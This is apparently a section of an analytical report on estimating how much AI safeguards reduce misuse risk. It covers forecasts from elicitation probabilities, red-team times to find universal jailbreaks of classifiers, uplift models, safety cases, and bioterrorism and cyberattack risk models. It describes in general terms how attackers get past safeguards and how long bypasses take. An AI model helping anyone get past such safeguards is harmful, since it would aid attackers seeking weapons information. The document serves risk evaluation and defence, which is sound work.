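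They then use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which is higher for more dangerous requests. Among the most dangerous requests, the logarithm of the fraction S that score above ψ should fall roughly along a straight line:

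ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. To predict the most dangerous request among n, they extend the line to the point where S is 1/n and convert the score there back into a probability.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the worst request in a hundred has an elicitation probability of one in a million (10⁻⁶), and the worst in a thousand has one in ten thousand (10⁻⁴). Testing ten times as many requests has shrunk the exponent by a third, from −6 to −4. If the pattern continues, the worst request in 10,000 has a probability of about 0.2%, and the worst in 100,000 about 1.7%. The test would probably have produced no harmful answers, but the measured probabilities would still have pointed to a risk at larger scale.

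Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The prediction was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores instead of only the highest. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is. The average error was a factor of about 50, so a single forecast is only a rough guide.

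They also predict the total risk, the chance of at least one harmful answer when each of n requests is sent once. This is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), the repeated-attempts formula with a separate probability for each request. The total risk can be high even if no single request is especially likely to produce a harmful answer. For example, if 100,000 requests each have a one in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of getting at least one is 63%.

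These experiments covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of requests. Going from a thousand requests to a billion would be a millionfold increase, and nobody has checked whether the line stays straight that far. The method also assumes that requests after release resemble those in the test. That may be reasonable for ordinary users, but attackers change their requests when the first ones fail.

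### Attackers who adapt

For the same reason, results against a fixed set of attacks usually overstate a safeguard's strength. The developer can train on those attacks, or on similar ones, until the safeguard blocks them, while an attacker keeps looking for attacks outside the set. Anthropic's first contest produced no universal bypass, but when Cunningham and colleagues tested their own version of the same design further, red-teamers found four, which took an average of 27 hours each. The lower refusal rate of their version may explain some of the difference, but they also identified two kinds of weakness that the earlier work had missed.

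Fixed sets of attacks are still useful for checking that an old weakness has not returned and for comparing two models. OpenAI tested Astra against jailbreaks from earlier periods and also ran new rounds of automated red-teaming. The new rounds are better evidence of how Astra would fare against someone who adapts their attacks, provided the attacking program is as inventive as a person.

Defenders can adapt as well. Anthropic left its classifiers unchanged throughout the public test, but in normal use it could investigate accounts that repeatedly triggered the classifiers and fix weaknesses as it found them. A bypass that took 30 hours to find might then work for only a few days, or for months if the attacker used it sparingly and nobody noticed. Most published tests stop when someone finds a bypass, so they don't measure how long the bypass would keep working.

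## How is a safeguard test turned into a change in risk?

A red team may report that a universal bypass took seven hours to find, but someone deciding whether to release a model needs to know how much that delay reduces risk. In May 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and several collaborators published a method for working this out. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents it as one of the paths developers could follow. The method centres on an "uplift model" by Clymer, Weinbaum, Kirk and others, which treats a safeguard as something that adds to the time attackers need.

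### The uplift model

The model covers a single route to harm, in which novices spend weeks or months trying to make a dangerous pathogen with an AI assistant's advice. Specialists in such threats estimate these quantities:

- a, the expected number of attempts a year
- D, the expected damage if an attempt succeeds
- f_T(t), the distribution of the time T that attackers put into an attempt
- p_none(t), the chance that an attempt of length t succeeds without an AI assistant

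They then use tests of the model's abilities to estimate p_pre(t), the same chance with an unguarded assistant, and Q, the number of dangerous requests an attacker makes per day or month. They use red-teaming to get E(r), the total time it takes to get past the safeguards for r requests.

With A_none standing for a world without the assistant and A_post for one with the safeguarded assistant, the equations are:

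(1) U(A_post) = R(A_post) − R(A_none)

(2) R(A_none) = aD ∫ p_none(t) f_T(t) dt

(3) R(A_post) = aD ∫ p_post(t) f_T(t) dt

(4) p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

For each possible length of attempt, the integrals multiply the chance of success by the share of attempts that last that long, then add up the results. Multiplying the total by a gives successes a year, and then multiplying by D gives expected harm. The published Equation 2 has p_pre where this report has p_none. This looks like a misprint, because R(A_none) is the risk with no assistant. Read literally, the published version would subtract the risk from an unguarded assistant, so nearly every safeguarded model would appear to make the world safer.

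Equation 4 uses the red-team result. Suppose an attacker makes two dangerous requests a day, so that 60 requests take 30 days with an unguarded assistant. If getting past the safeguards adds a day per request, the same 60 requests take 90 days. The equation gives the attacker the same chance of success after 90 days with safeguards as after 30 days without them. Because of this delay, attackers who stop after a fixed time are less likely to succeed.

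U is the risk that the assistant still adds with its safeguards on, and a developer has to keep it below a limit. The safeguard's own effect is instead R(A_pre) − R(A_post), where R(A_pre) is the same integral with p_pre. Both quantities can be calculated from the same inputs.

### A worked example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 100 attempts a year, most of them short, and that safeguards triple the time an attacker needs.

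| Length of attempt | Attempts a year | Success without AI | Success with unguarded AI | Success with guarded AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 60 | 0 | 0.1% | 0 |
| 3 months | 30 | 0.1% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 12 months | 10 | 1% | 5% | 1.5% |
| Expected successes a year | | 0.13 | 0.86 | 0.18 |

The last column is calculated from the tripling of the time needed. Three months with safeguards are equivalent to one month without them, so the success rate is 0.1%. Twelve months with safeguards are equivalent to four without, so the rate is about 1.5%, a little above the 1% for three months without safeguards. One month with safeguards is equivalent to only ten days without, which is too short to succeed.

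The safeguard removes 0.68 successes a year, or 79% of the 0.86 that would occur with the unguarded assistant. Withholding help could remove at most 0.73, because 0.13 would occur even without the assistant's help. The guarded assistant therefore still adds 0.05 successes a year.

The ten attackers who keep going for a year account for half of the reduction and for 0.15 of the 0.18 successes that remain. The result therefore depends heavily on how many attackers are that persistent, and there are few cases to estimate that number from.

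The absolute reduction in risk is proportional to the number of attempts. With one attempt a year instead of 100, the safeguard would still remove 79% of the risk, but the absolute reduction would shrink to 0.0068 successes a year, or about 68 basis points. The red team's results don't include the number of attempts, so two analysts who agree on those results could still differ a hundredfold in their estimates of the absolute reduction.

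Equation 4 also needs a lower limit that isn't stated in the model. The success rate with safeguards should never fall below the rate without AI, because an attacker can always ignore the assistant. If safeguards made everything take ten times as long, a year of guarded work would achieve as much as five weeks of unguarded work, and the equation would give a success rate of about 0.2%, even though the attacker would have a 1% chance without the assistant.

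### The six assumptions

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the model. They say that some are false, but that a developer can make all of them conservative by choosing values that overstate the risk.

1. Novices can cause large-scale harm by this route only if they spend at least two weeks on it.
2. The number of attempts a year is fixed, and they start evenly over time.
3. Attempts are independent of one another.
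4. The assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt requires.
5. Attackers who face safeguards make the same requests in the same order as they otherwise would, and simply take longer.
6. Attackers aim for a fixed number of requests a day and would gain little from more.

Expected successes add up whether or not the attempts are independent, so the figure of 0.18 would stand. Links between attempts change how the successes are distributed. An average of 0.18 a year could mean one success in 18% of years, or ten successes at once in 1.8% of years.

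The assumption that the number of attempts is fixed is harder to defend. If an unguarded assistant led another 50 people a year to try, and they were as persistent as the rest, expected successes would be 1.29 instead of 0.86. A safeguard that deterred those 50 people and slowed the others would prevent 1.11 expected successes instead of 0.68. The model also assumes that attackers are equally persistent with and without safeguards. Some might give up sooner when the assistant keeps refusing, which would make the safeguard more valuable. Others might keep going. If every attacker worked three times as long to make up for the delay, expected successes per 100 attempts would return to 0.86, and the safeguard would only have delayed them.

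Assuming the assistant changes only time also excludes the possibility that it makes a successful attack worse, because D is the same with and without AI.

The assumptions about requests could distort the estimate the most, because they determine whether a safeguard slows the whole project or only its start. The example assumes that every request takes extra time, but someone with a universal bypass spends most of the extra time finding it. Suppose finding one takes half a month and the assistant then answers everything. An attempt of one, three or twelve months is then equivalent to half a month, two and a half months or eleven and a half months of unguarded work. Interpolating linearly between the points in the table, with a success rate of zero at ten days, gives success rates of 0.02%, 0.78% and 4.8%. Expected successes are then 0.73 a year, only 0.13 fewer than without the safeguard.

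So the same safeguard could remove most of the risk or very little of it, depending on the shape of E(r). Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) gives some evidence about that shape from the public contest described in the previous section. The four people who answered all eight questions needed 50 hours on average, and none took less than about 33. Even after answering seven questions, they spent at least three more hours of active effort on the last. At three hours each, another 60 questions would take 180 hours, or about a month of full-time work. This suggests that the time needed per question falls after someone finds a bypass but doesn't drop to zero. These times don't apply to current systems, because the contest used an earlier version of the classifiers.

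An attacker might also need very little help. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) considers someone who gets a detailed plan in a single session and carries it out without the assistant. Anthropic thinks attackers with months to spend are far more likely to benefit from continuing advice, but says it can't be confident about this and would be less confident in its safeguards if this view were wrong.

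### When a bypass appears after release

A safeguard that held up in testing can fail later, when many more people are trying to defeat it and one of them may publish a universal bypass. Clymer and colleagues simulate a sudden and complete failure. Their program starts attempts at random times, has attackers progress at the slower pace that safeguards impose, and removes the safeguards on a chosen day. Attackers who are partway through keep their progress: the program finds the point on the curve for attempts without safeguards that matches their chance of success so far, and they continue from there at the faster pace.

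Averaged over many runs, the yearly risk stays level while the safeguards hold. It climbs after the bypass appears and levels off again once all current attackers have worked without safeguards from the start. In the published run, the risk takes three months to cross the developer's threshold. The hypothetical developer promises to fix any such problem within one month, by improving the safeguards or restricting access, so a fix made on schedule would come before the risk crosses the threshold.

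The three months come from example values for the success curves, the length of attempts and the threshold, not from measurements. With the invented numbers above, the delay depends heavily on the threshold. If successes count on the day an attempt ends, the rate starts at about 0.18 a year and climbs towards 0.86 after the bypass appears. It passes 0.3 after three weeks, 0.5 after a little over two months, and 0.7 after about six and a half months. A developer that took a month to respond would be too late for the 0.3 threshold but would act more than five months before the rate reached 0.7.

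The simulation assumes that the bypass restores the assistant's full usefulness, which is probably too pessimistic, since many bypasses make a model's answers worse. It also assumes that the bypass doesn't change the number of attempts, which could be too optimistic if news of the bypass encourages people to try. If an attack takes days instead of months, even a prompt response comes too late. Clymer and colleagues leave such fast attacks as an open question.

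They also call the one-month limit arbitrary, and repairs can take longer than planned. In 2025 Anthropic expected that it could often adjust its classifiers within one to ten days, but that deeper weaknesses might take weeks or months to fix. By February 2026 it had fixed all but the most recent bypasses reported through its bounty programme and by outside testers, but it acknowledged that the fixes had taken longer than it had hoped.

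### From an estimate to a safety case

The uplift model is one part of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Formal use of safety cases began in Britain's nuclear industry in 1965 and has spread to fields such as healthcare and self-driving cars. The simplest kind for AI is an "inability" argument, that a model couldn't cause the harm even if it tried or someone misused it. AISI expects developers of more capable systems to need more complex arguments, including ones about safeguards.

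In the example by Clymer and colleagues, the main claim is that the assistant does not raise risk above a set threshold. Three claims support it. The first is that only the route to harm under study could raise the risk that far. The second is that the risk stays below the threshold while the safeguards are in place and the developer follows its policies. Those policies are to test before release, keep testing afterwards, and correct a dangerous deployment within a month. The third is that the developer will keep the safeguards in place.

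Each claim needs its own evidence. For the red-team result to be valid, for instance, the testers must be at least as skilled as the attackers, have the same resources and be paid well for succeeding. They can work on the requests in any order, whereas a real attacker would need the answers in a useful order. This makes the testers' job easier, so it would tend to overstate the risk rather than understate it.

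The evidence that the safeguards will stay in place is weaker. Clymer and colleagues cite the developer's commitments and argue that nobody outside the company is likely to be both able and motivated to remove the safeguards. But a company can also leave them off itself. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that its biological classifiers had not run on contractors' traffic for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026. How much risk this added depends on who the contractors were and what they asked. The time red-teamers take to defeat a classifier doesn't show whether it is switched off somewhere else. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises how researchers build safety cases for frontier AI and calls for attention to a system's whole life, which is better suited to catching such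 lapses than a test before release.

In a safety case, which has to show that a model is safe enough, it also makes sense to err towards overstating the risk. But the same caution can exaggerate a safeguard's benefit. If the specialists in the worked example doubled their estimate of the number of attempts as a precaution, the risk that the guarded assistant adds would rise from 0.05 to 0.10 successes a year. The reduction credited to the safeguard would also double, from 0.68 to 1.36. Someone comparing the safeguard with other ways to spend money would need the best estimate of each input, not the most cautious one.

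### Has a developer published such a calculation?

Anthropic has published detailed arguments about its safeguards but no figure for expected harm. In its 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic wrote that confident quantitative statements about catastrophic risk from this kind of misuse were "not currently feasible". It instead chose a largely qualitative standard of identifying the most likely paths to harm and putting significant obstacles in the way.

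Anthropic's policy now requires regular reports that assess overall risk by considering capabilities, threats and safeguards together. In the February 2026 report, Anthropic rated its models' contribution to catastrophic risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". Because such ratings are verbal, a reader can't use them to calculate how much the classifiers reduced the risk. In August 2026 Anthropic expressed the expected harm from misaligned models as a sum of products, but it mostly described the factors in words such as "low".

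Anthropic first said in 2025, and repeated in February, that it expected highly effective, publicly known universal bypasses to be available on at most one day in every five to ten. This is the nearest thing to an input for the uplift model. In the worked example, if an attacker worked at full speed one day in five and at a third of full speed on the rest, their average pace would be 47% of the unguarded pace instead of 33%. Expected successes would rise from 0.18 to about 0.31 a year, and the safeguard would prevent 0.55 a year instead of 0.68. If bypasses were available one day in ten, it would prevent about 0.62.

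This calculation could err in either direction. For more than six months before the February report, Anthropic knew of no publicly available universal bypass, so the true share of open days may be close to zero. But the calculation assumes that attackers need the assistant equally every day. Anthropic expects them to need answers to dozens of questions over weeks or months, and someone who could save those questions for the open days might lose very little of the assistant's help.

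The success curves would be harder to estimate. Anthropic's evidence includes a trial in which people had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with Claude Opus 4 scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for those with only the internet, but every plan contained critical failures. The scores don't measure how likely someone is to succeed after three months or twelve. Anthropic acknowledges that its tests are hard to translate into real-world risk, for much the same reasons that limit the uplift trials described earlier.

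Researchers outside the companies have had similar trouble. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes expected harm as the basis for limits on misuse and builds risk models for cyberattacks and biology. It could draw on public records of incidents for cyberattacks, but it found the evidence on biology too limited to support a numerical limit. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) estimates harm without explicitly modelling whether attackers can get past a model's safeguards, and notes that this will matter more as safeguards improve.

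Clymer and colleagues call their model a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and they advise caution wherever a safety case depends on its details. They still think an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none. That seems right for finding out which inputs matter. In the worked example, a developer would learn less from rerunning the contest with more participants than from measuring whether the twentieth dangerous request is as hard to get answered as the first.

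## How do risk models compare measures that act at different points?

The uplift model by Clymer and colleagues deals with one kind of safeguard on one route to harm. To compare that safeguard with DNA-order screening or a stockpile of vaccines, an analyst needs a model that runs all the way from the attackers to the victims, with a place in it for each measure. Three recent models of misuse share a common form. The analyst divides the risk into pathways, each a particular kind of attacker using a particular kind of attack, multiplies four quantities for each pathway, and adds up the results:

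expected harm per year = Σ (actors × attempts per actor × chance of success × harm per success)

A measure affects the sum by changing one of its quantities. Because the quantities for each pathway are multiplied together, halving any one of them halves the expected harm from that pathway, wherever in the chain the measure acts. For example, a filter that halves attackers' chance of success reduces expected harm as much as a treatment that halves the deaths from each success.

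How much a measure reduces risk depends on whether the attacker has alternative routes. If an attacker has to complete every step, the chance of success is the product of the chances for each step, and a measure that makes one step impossible stops the whole attack. If the attacker can use either of two routes, which work with chances p₁ and p₂, the chance of success is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). Suppose someone can break into a company's network by tricking an employee or through a software flaw, and each has a 40% chance of working. Together they give a 64% chance. Training that made employees impossible to trick would lower it to 40%, a cut of just over a third. An analyst who overlooked the software flaw would wrongly credit the training with removing the entire risk.

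### Six parameters for a lone attacker

In *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, written for the research organisation GovAI in 2025, Luca Righetti applies this form to individuals and groups of up to five who try to start an epidemic without direction from a state or terrorist organisation. He counts an outbreak as an epidemic if it kills more than 10,000 people within three years. His model has six parameters:

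- A, the number of people with a given level of education and enough money
- L, the share of them who could make a known virus in a working laboratory
- O, the share of those who would also overcome the practical obstacles outside a laboratory, such as order screening and the police
- R, the share who would try in a given year
- E, the chance that a release grows into an epidemic
- D, the number of deaths if it does

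He estimates A, L, O and R separately for three groups, first for today and then for a future in which AI has crossed two thresholds. AI crosses the first when a randomised trial shows that it raises the share of science graduates who can complete the laboratory work by ten percentage points. It crosses the second when a panel of judges gives attack plans that graduates write with AI an average score of seven out of nine. A ten-point gain is about the largest that the Active Site trial could not rule out for mid-2025 models.

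| | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (A) | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a virus (L), today → with AI | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.05% → 1% |
| Would overcome practical obstacles (O) | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try each year, per million (R), today → with AI | 0.3 → 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Releases per 1,000 years (A × L × O × R) | 5.9 → 11.7 | 1.6 → 34.3 | 0.3 → 10.4 |

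The three groups together would release a virus about 8 times per 1,000 years today and 56 times with AI. Righetti puts E at about 20% in both cases, which gives a yearly chance of an epidemic of 0.15% today and 1.1% with AI. The 0.15% and 1.0% (1.05% before rounding) in the first section come from his simulations, which draw each parameter from a range of values. The simulations also give 2,000 expected deaths a year today and 14,000 with AI.

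In Righetti's simulations, the number of people able to carry out an attack rises elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the risk rises only sevenfold. Most of the newly capable people are not biologists, and he thinks they are less likely than biologists to try. He leaves O unchanged, even though one of the two thresholds concerns operational planning, because he assumes that two adjustments to O roughly cancel. He doubles R for everyone without a biology PhD, reasoning that more people will try if they expect to succeed. Without that doubling, the table's inputs give a yearly chance of an epidemic with AI of about 0.7% instead of 1.1%. Nearly half of the increase therefore comes from an assumption about motivation, which no uplift trial could test.

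Righetti's figure for L also includes an estimate of how long attackers persist, which the uplift model needs but lacks. From terrorism case studies, surveys and data on diets and gym membership, he estimates that of those who put in a month of effort, 32% would continue for three months, 16% for six and 8% for a year. In a survey, the median respondent gave a science graduate a 0.8% chance of success after three months, 3.5% after six and 7% after twelve. Multiplying each chance by the share of people who get that far but no further gives 0.16 × 0.8% + 0.08 × 3.5% + 0.08 × 7%, or about 1%, which is his value for L. Righetti calculates that people who persist for at least a year account for 63% of the successes. Because most novices would give up within months, AI would have to speed up the work a great deal to make most of them dangerous.

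### A mislabelled parameter

Righetti's summary tables describe O as the share of people who "would still be caught or stopped", but his detailed table labels nearly the same figures as success rates. The totals show that O is a success rate. On that reading, the inputs above imply that about 98,000 people could carry out an attack today, close to the 89,000 in his simulations. If O were the share stopped, the number would be about 233,000.

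Even with the right reading, multiplying the rounded values doesn't give exactly the printed totals. One likely reason is that the totals are medians of many simulations, which need not equal the product of the median inputs. The values of O for people without a biology PhD are also inconsistent, at 26% in one table, 33% in another and 50% in the accompanying text. Using 50% would raise today's risk from 0.15% to 0.19%, a small change compared with the other uncertainties.

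The wrong label is easy to miss because both readings give almost the same chance of an epidemic today, 0.15% and 0.17%. But biology PhDs account for 76% of the releases if O is a success rate and only 38% if it is the share stopped. Someone using the model to value order screening could also take the label literally and enter better screening as a higher O, which would raise the calculated risk.

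### The same measures, ranked in different units

Each kind of measure acts on one or two of the six parameters. Safeguards on AI models lower L by withholding help with laboratory work, and might lower R if fewer people think an attack would succeed. Order screening lowers O, and medical treatment lowers D. Quarantine lowers E if it contains an outbreak early, and D if it only slows one down.

Righetti's two AI scenarios assume no added mitigations. He names classifiers, filtering of training data and restricted access as measures that could substantially reduce the risk, but doesn't estimate their effects. The table below starts from his totals for the scenario with AI and applies three measures with invented effects. The column for epidemics with more than 10 million deaths assumes that D follows a lognormal distribution with Righetti's 90% interval of 0.1 to 10 million deaths. Lognormal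 distributions are a common choice for quantities that range over several orders of magnitude.

| Measure | Yearly chance of an epidemic | Yearly chance of one with over 10 million deaths | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.05% | 0.053% | 14,000 |
| Model safeguard removes half the laboratory skill that AI adds (L) | 0.61% | 0.031% | 8,200 |
| Order screening stops 30% of attacks that would have gone ahead (O) | 0.74% | 0.037% | 9,800 |
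| Medical response halves the deaths in each epidemic (D) | 1.05% | 0.017% | 7,000 |

The safeguard reduces the chance of an epidemic the most, by 44 basis points, while the medical response doesn't reduce it at all. But the medical response saves the most lives, 7,000 a year, compared with 5,800 for the safeguard and 4,200 for screening. It also does the most to prevent epidemics that kill more than 10 million people, because many that would have killed between 10 and 20 million now kill fewer than 10 million. A funder who measures risk in basis points therefore has to decide what counts as a catastrophe before comparing the measures, because a threshold far below the typical death toll makes the medical response look worthless.

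The medical response leaves the chance of an epidemic at exactly 1.05% only if E stays fixed. Halving the deaths would take some small epidemics below the 10,000-death threshold, but only about one in 500 under the same lognormal curve.

Righetti's own figures contain a similar reversal. In a further scenario, AI also helps attackers find a virus that is likely to spread widely. This raises the yearly chance of an epidemic from 1.05% to 1.3% and expected deaths from 14,000 to 52,000. Help with laboratory work and planning therefore adds 90 basis points and 12,000 deaths, while help with finding a virus adds 25 basis points and 38,000 deaths. A developer that could withhold only one of these kinds of help would choose differently depending on the unit. (The comparison is slightly unfair to laboratory help, because the model counts help with finding a virus only after the other kind has already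 multiplied the number of attackers.)

Calling these totals expected deaths is also inaccurate, because expected harm is an average and Righetti describes the 2,000 as a median, the value that half of his simulations fall below. The average is higher because a few simulations produce very high death tolls. If the totals followed a lognormal curve with the intervals he reports, the average would be about four times the median, both with and without AI. The medical response would then save about 28,000 lives a year instead of 7,000. It would still rank first, because the same factor applies to all three measures.

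### Whom a measure stops

The sum over groups shows which attackers a measure affects. Suppose that better order screening halves O for everyone except biology PhDs, who can more easily give a legitimate reason for an order. Today this would cut the risk by only 12%, or about 2 basis points a year, because biology PhDs account for most of the risk. In the scenario with AI, where they account for only a fifth of the releases, the same screening would cut the risk by 40%, or about 42 basis points a year, which is more than twenty times the reduction today.

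Changes in skill and motivation also amplify each other. Righetti finds that expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year if only science graduates' laboratory success rate rises, to 10%, and below 33,000 if only their attempt rate rises, to one in a million. If both rise, expected deaths exceed 100,000 a year. A measure that limits either one therefore prevents more deaths if the other has already risen.

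### How far apart are the estimates?

Righetti's 90% interval for the yearly chance of an epidemic runs from 0.02% to 1.4% today and from 0.15% to 13% with AI. His 90% interval for yearly deaths with AI runs from 1,200 to 305,000. Much of the uncertainty comes from R. For biologists alone, his interval for R spans a factor of 100, and he sets the central value partly by comparison with other rare crimes, such as attempts to assassinate American presidents, which occur at about 0.1 per million people a year.

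Halving the deaths in each epidemic would save 600 lives a year at the bottom of that interval and more than 150,000 at the top. But the comparison between two measures can be much more certain than the value of either. At every point in the interval, halving D saves five-thirds as many lives as cutting O by 30% for everyone, because the number of attackers, their motives and the size of the epidemic affect both results equally and cancel out. A model whose total is off by a factor of ten might therefore still give a fairly reliable comparison of treatment and screening. The factors no longer cancel if a measure affects some groups more than others, and judging whether either measure is worth its cost still requires an estimate of the lives it would save.

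Six specialists and five superforecasters (generalists with a record of accurate forecasts) reviewed the model in the spring of 2025. They gave a range for every parameter and then an overall estimate, which could differ from the model's result. Their median estimates for the yearly chance of an epidemic were 0.1% today and 0.6% with AI, with deaths rising from 2,000 to 8,000. They had read a draft containing Righetti's own estimates, so their broad agreement is weaker support than if they had worked independently. Even so, some reviewers' ranges for the same parameter did not overlap.

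The six specialists differed from Righetti most on how much AI adds. Their median estimate of expected deaths per year rose only from 5,000 without AI's help to 7,000 with it. By these medians, a safeguard that removed all of the AI's help would save about 2,000 lives a year, compared with 12,000 by Righetti's estimate. Subtracting medians is only a rough guide, since the median specialist may differ between the two questions. The safeguard's value depends on the number of deaths AI adds, and the two estimates of that number differ by a factor of six even though the estimates of total deaths look similar.

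### Nine models of cyberattacks

Cyberattacks happen all the time, so modellers have far more data on them. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, published in December 2025, researchers led by the organisation SaferAI built nine models, each for a different type of attack. They worked in six steps:

1. Choose scenarios that represent the range of possible attacks.
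2. Break each scenario into the number of actors, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage. Divide the chance of success further, using a public catalogue of attackers' tactics.
3. Estimate each quantity for attackers who make little or no use of AI, from case studies and threat reports.
4. Choose test scores that can serve as evidence of how much AI helps. SaferAI used two sets of hacking tasks, Cybench and BountyBench.
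5. Ask experts how each quantity would change if an AI system could complete tasks of a given difficulty.
6. Draw values at random from the experts' ranges many times over, to turn the separate estimates into a distribution of yearly damage.

Because the models take test scores as inputs, an analyst can estimate the risk from a new AI system by entering its scores, without asking the experts again. This works only while scores still differ enough to distinguish systems, and by July 2026 the best systems were solving about 93% of Cybench.

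In a Delphi study of one scenario, nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates, discussed their disagreements and then gave estimates again. They disagreed much more about quantities with no upper limit, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. Their estimates also diverged more as the test tasks became harder. The models' forecasts are therefore least certain for more capable AI.

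SaferAI also used language models to simulate experts, since covering nine scenarios would take many human panels. The simulated experts' probabilities were close to the humans'. They often predicted much less uplift on the other quantities, so their estimates of total risk were lower, and the gap widened as tasks got harder. They also expressed less uncertainty, especially about more capable AI. The humans covered only one scenario, so the results across all nine depend heavily on the simulated experts. If the humans are right, those results probably understate the risk from advanced systems, but nobody knows which group is more accurate.

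The AI systems available at the time increased the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios. None of the four main quantities explained most of the increase in every scenario, and AI did not consistently help unskilled attackers more than skilled ones. The tactics AI helped with most were getting into a network, running malicious code and doing the final damage. SaferAI advises against using the exact numbers to make decisions for now, and offers them mainly to help experts pinpoint where they disagree.

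SaferAI suggests that defenders could use the results to concentrate on the tactics where AI helps attackers most. This advice suits measures that withhold the AI's help better than it suits ordinary defences. Suppose AI triples attackers' chance of success at one required step and raises it by a tenth at another. Withholding the AI's help would cut the expected harm by two-thirds at the first step but by only 9% at the second. An ordinary defence that halves attackers' chance of success, with or without AI, would halve the expected harm at either step, so the defender should pick whichever step is cheaper to defend, even if AI hardly helps with it. The nine models leave out safeguards on the AI systems themselves, so an analyst can't use the models directly to compare a classifier with a better firewall.

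### A multiplier for how a model is released

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (July 2026), Anterola and colleagues do include a term for safeguards. They first estimate the yearly harm that a model would add if anyone could use it over the internet, then multiply by a factor s that depends on how the developer releases it:

harm under release condition r = s × harm under public access

Public access has a multiplier of 1, and open weights have a multiplier of 2. The effect of an intervention is the difference between two multipliers, multiplied by the harm under public access.

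For example, they assume 50,000 attempts a year to take over a large company's network and demand a ransom. AI adds 10% more, or 5,000. They assume that 60% of these extra attempts succeed, because Claude Mythos Preview completed 6 of 10 trials of a simulated 32-step attack. At $4 million per success, the added harm is $12 billion a year. The total for ten such pathways is $67.9 billion.

| Release condition | Multiplier | Added harm a year |
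|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Public access | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted customers only | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| Developer's own staff only | about 0 | under $0.01 billion |

The ranges exist because a measure works better against some attackers than others. Low-skilled criminals rarely get through identity checks, but government hackers can pose as legitimate customers. The multiplier for vetted access is therefore 90 times higher for the most capable group than for the least capable. By these figures, safety filters prevent $28.6 billion of harm a year, and vetting customers prevents nearly all of it.

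However, the multipliers are the least well-supported numbers in the model. Anterola and colleagues call them "uncited author priors", meaning starting guesses with no source behind them. Each is meant to summarise five things:

s = access × capability × speed × evasion + leakage

Access is the share of attackers who can use the model, and capability is how much of the model's ability they retain. Speed is how fast they can work relative to what public access would allow, and evasion is the chance that the developer fails to detect them. Leakage covers other routes to the model, such as stolen weights.

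With invented numbers, a filter might turn away 30% of attackers and, for the rest, reduce the model's ability by 20%, halve their speed and get 20% of them detected. Multiplying the fractions that remain gives 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.22, and adding leakage of 0.02 gives 0.24. The filter would then prevent about $51 billion of harm a year instead of $29 billion. Red-team tests could measure the loss of ability by the drop in accuracy under a bypass, and the loss of speed by the extra hours attackers need. Other inputs, such as how often identity checks accept an impostor, would have to come from separate audits.

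Uncertainty in the multipliers matters most where the model seems to give a clear answer. Anterola and colleagues compare each total with a reference level of $1 billion a year, a figure taken from a California law's threshold for catastrophic damage. A developer would have to reduce exposure to 1.5% of its level under public access to get below that reference level. The multipliers for vetted customers average about 0.5%, so vetted access would fail the test if the true values were just over three times higher. Anterola and colleagues therefore treat the 1.5% as a target for auditors to check, and don't claim that any existing scheme meets it.

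The figure of $67.9 billion is also unreliable. It scales with an estimate of total cybercrime that ranges from $100 billion to $1 trillion a year, and it leaves out the help AI gives to defenders. Nearly three-quarters of it comes from common crimes such as phishing. A model that failed every trial of the simulated attack would still add $49.9 billion by this method, so the model's result on the main capability test changes the total by less than the guessed multiplier for safety filters does. Anterola and colleagues also note that multiplying the chances of success at each step of a network takeover gives 8.4%, about a seventh of the 60% they take from the test, and they don't resolve the conflict.

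Anterola and colleagues give no number for biology, where there are no comparable records to check one against. There have been almost no attempts at a sophisticated biological attack, nobody has observed a complete success, and the casualties are hypothetical. They would want a test that covers the whole chain of steps, that researchers outside one company have validated, and that the best models have not already mastered, but they found none that meets all three conditions. Existing tests mostly measure knowledge and design, where AI already does well. There are few agreed tests for the practical steps that still stop most attackers.

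Righetti gives numbers for biology anyway, arguing that explicit guesses are easier to dispute than hidden ones. That seems reasonable for comparing two measures, where many of the guesses cancel out, but less so for setting a legal limit, which requires an accurate total. In both cases the missing values have to come from expert judgement, and how far to trust them depends on how well experts can estimate things that have never happened.

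## What do experts think particular measures would achieve, and how accurate are they?

Researchers can also leave out the risk model and ask specialists directly how much safer a measure would make the world. Expert elicitation of this kind is fairly quick, and it can cover measures that no trial or red team could test, such as a law not yet passed.

### What the July 2025 study found

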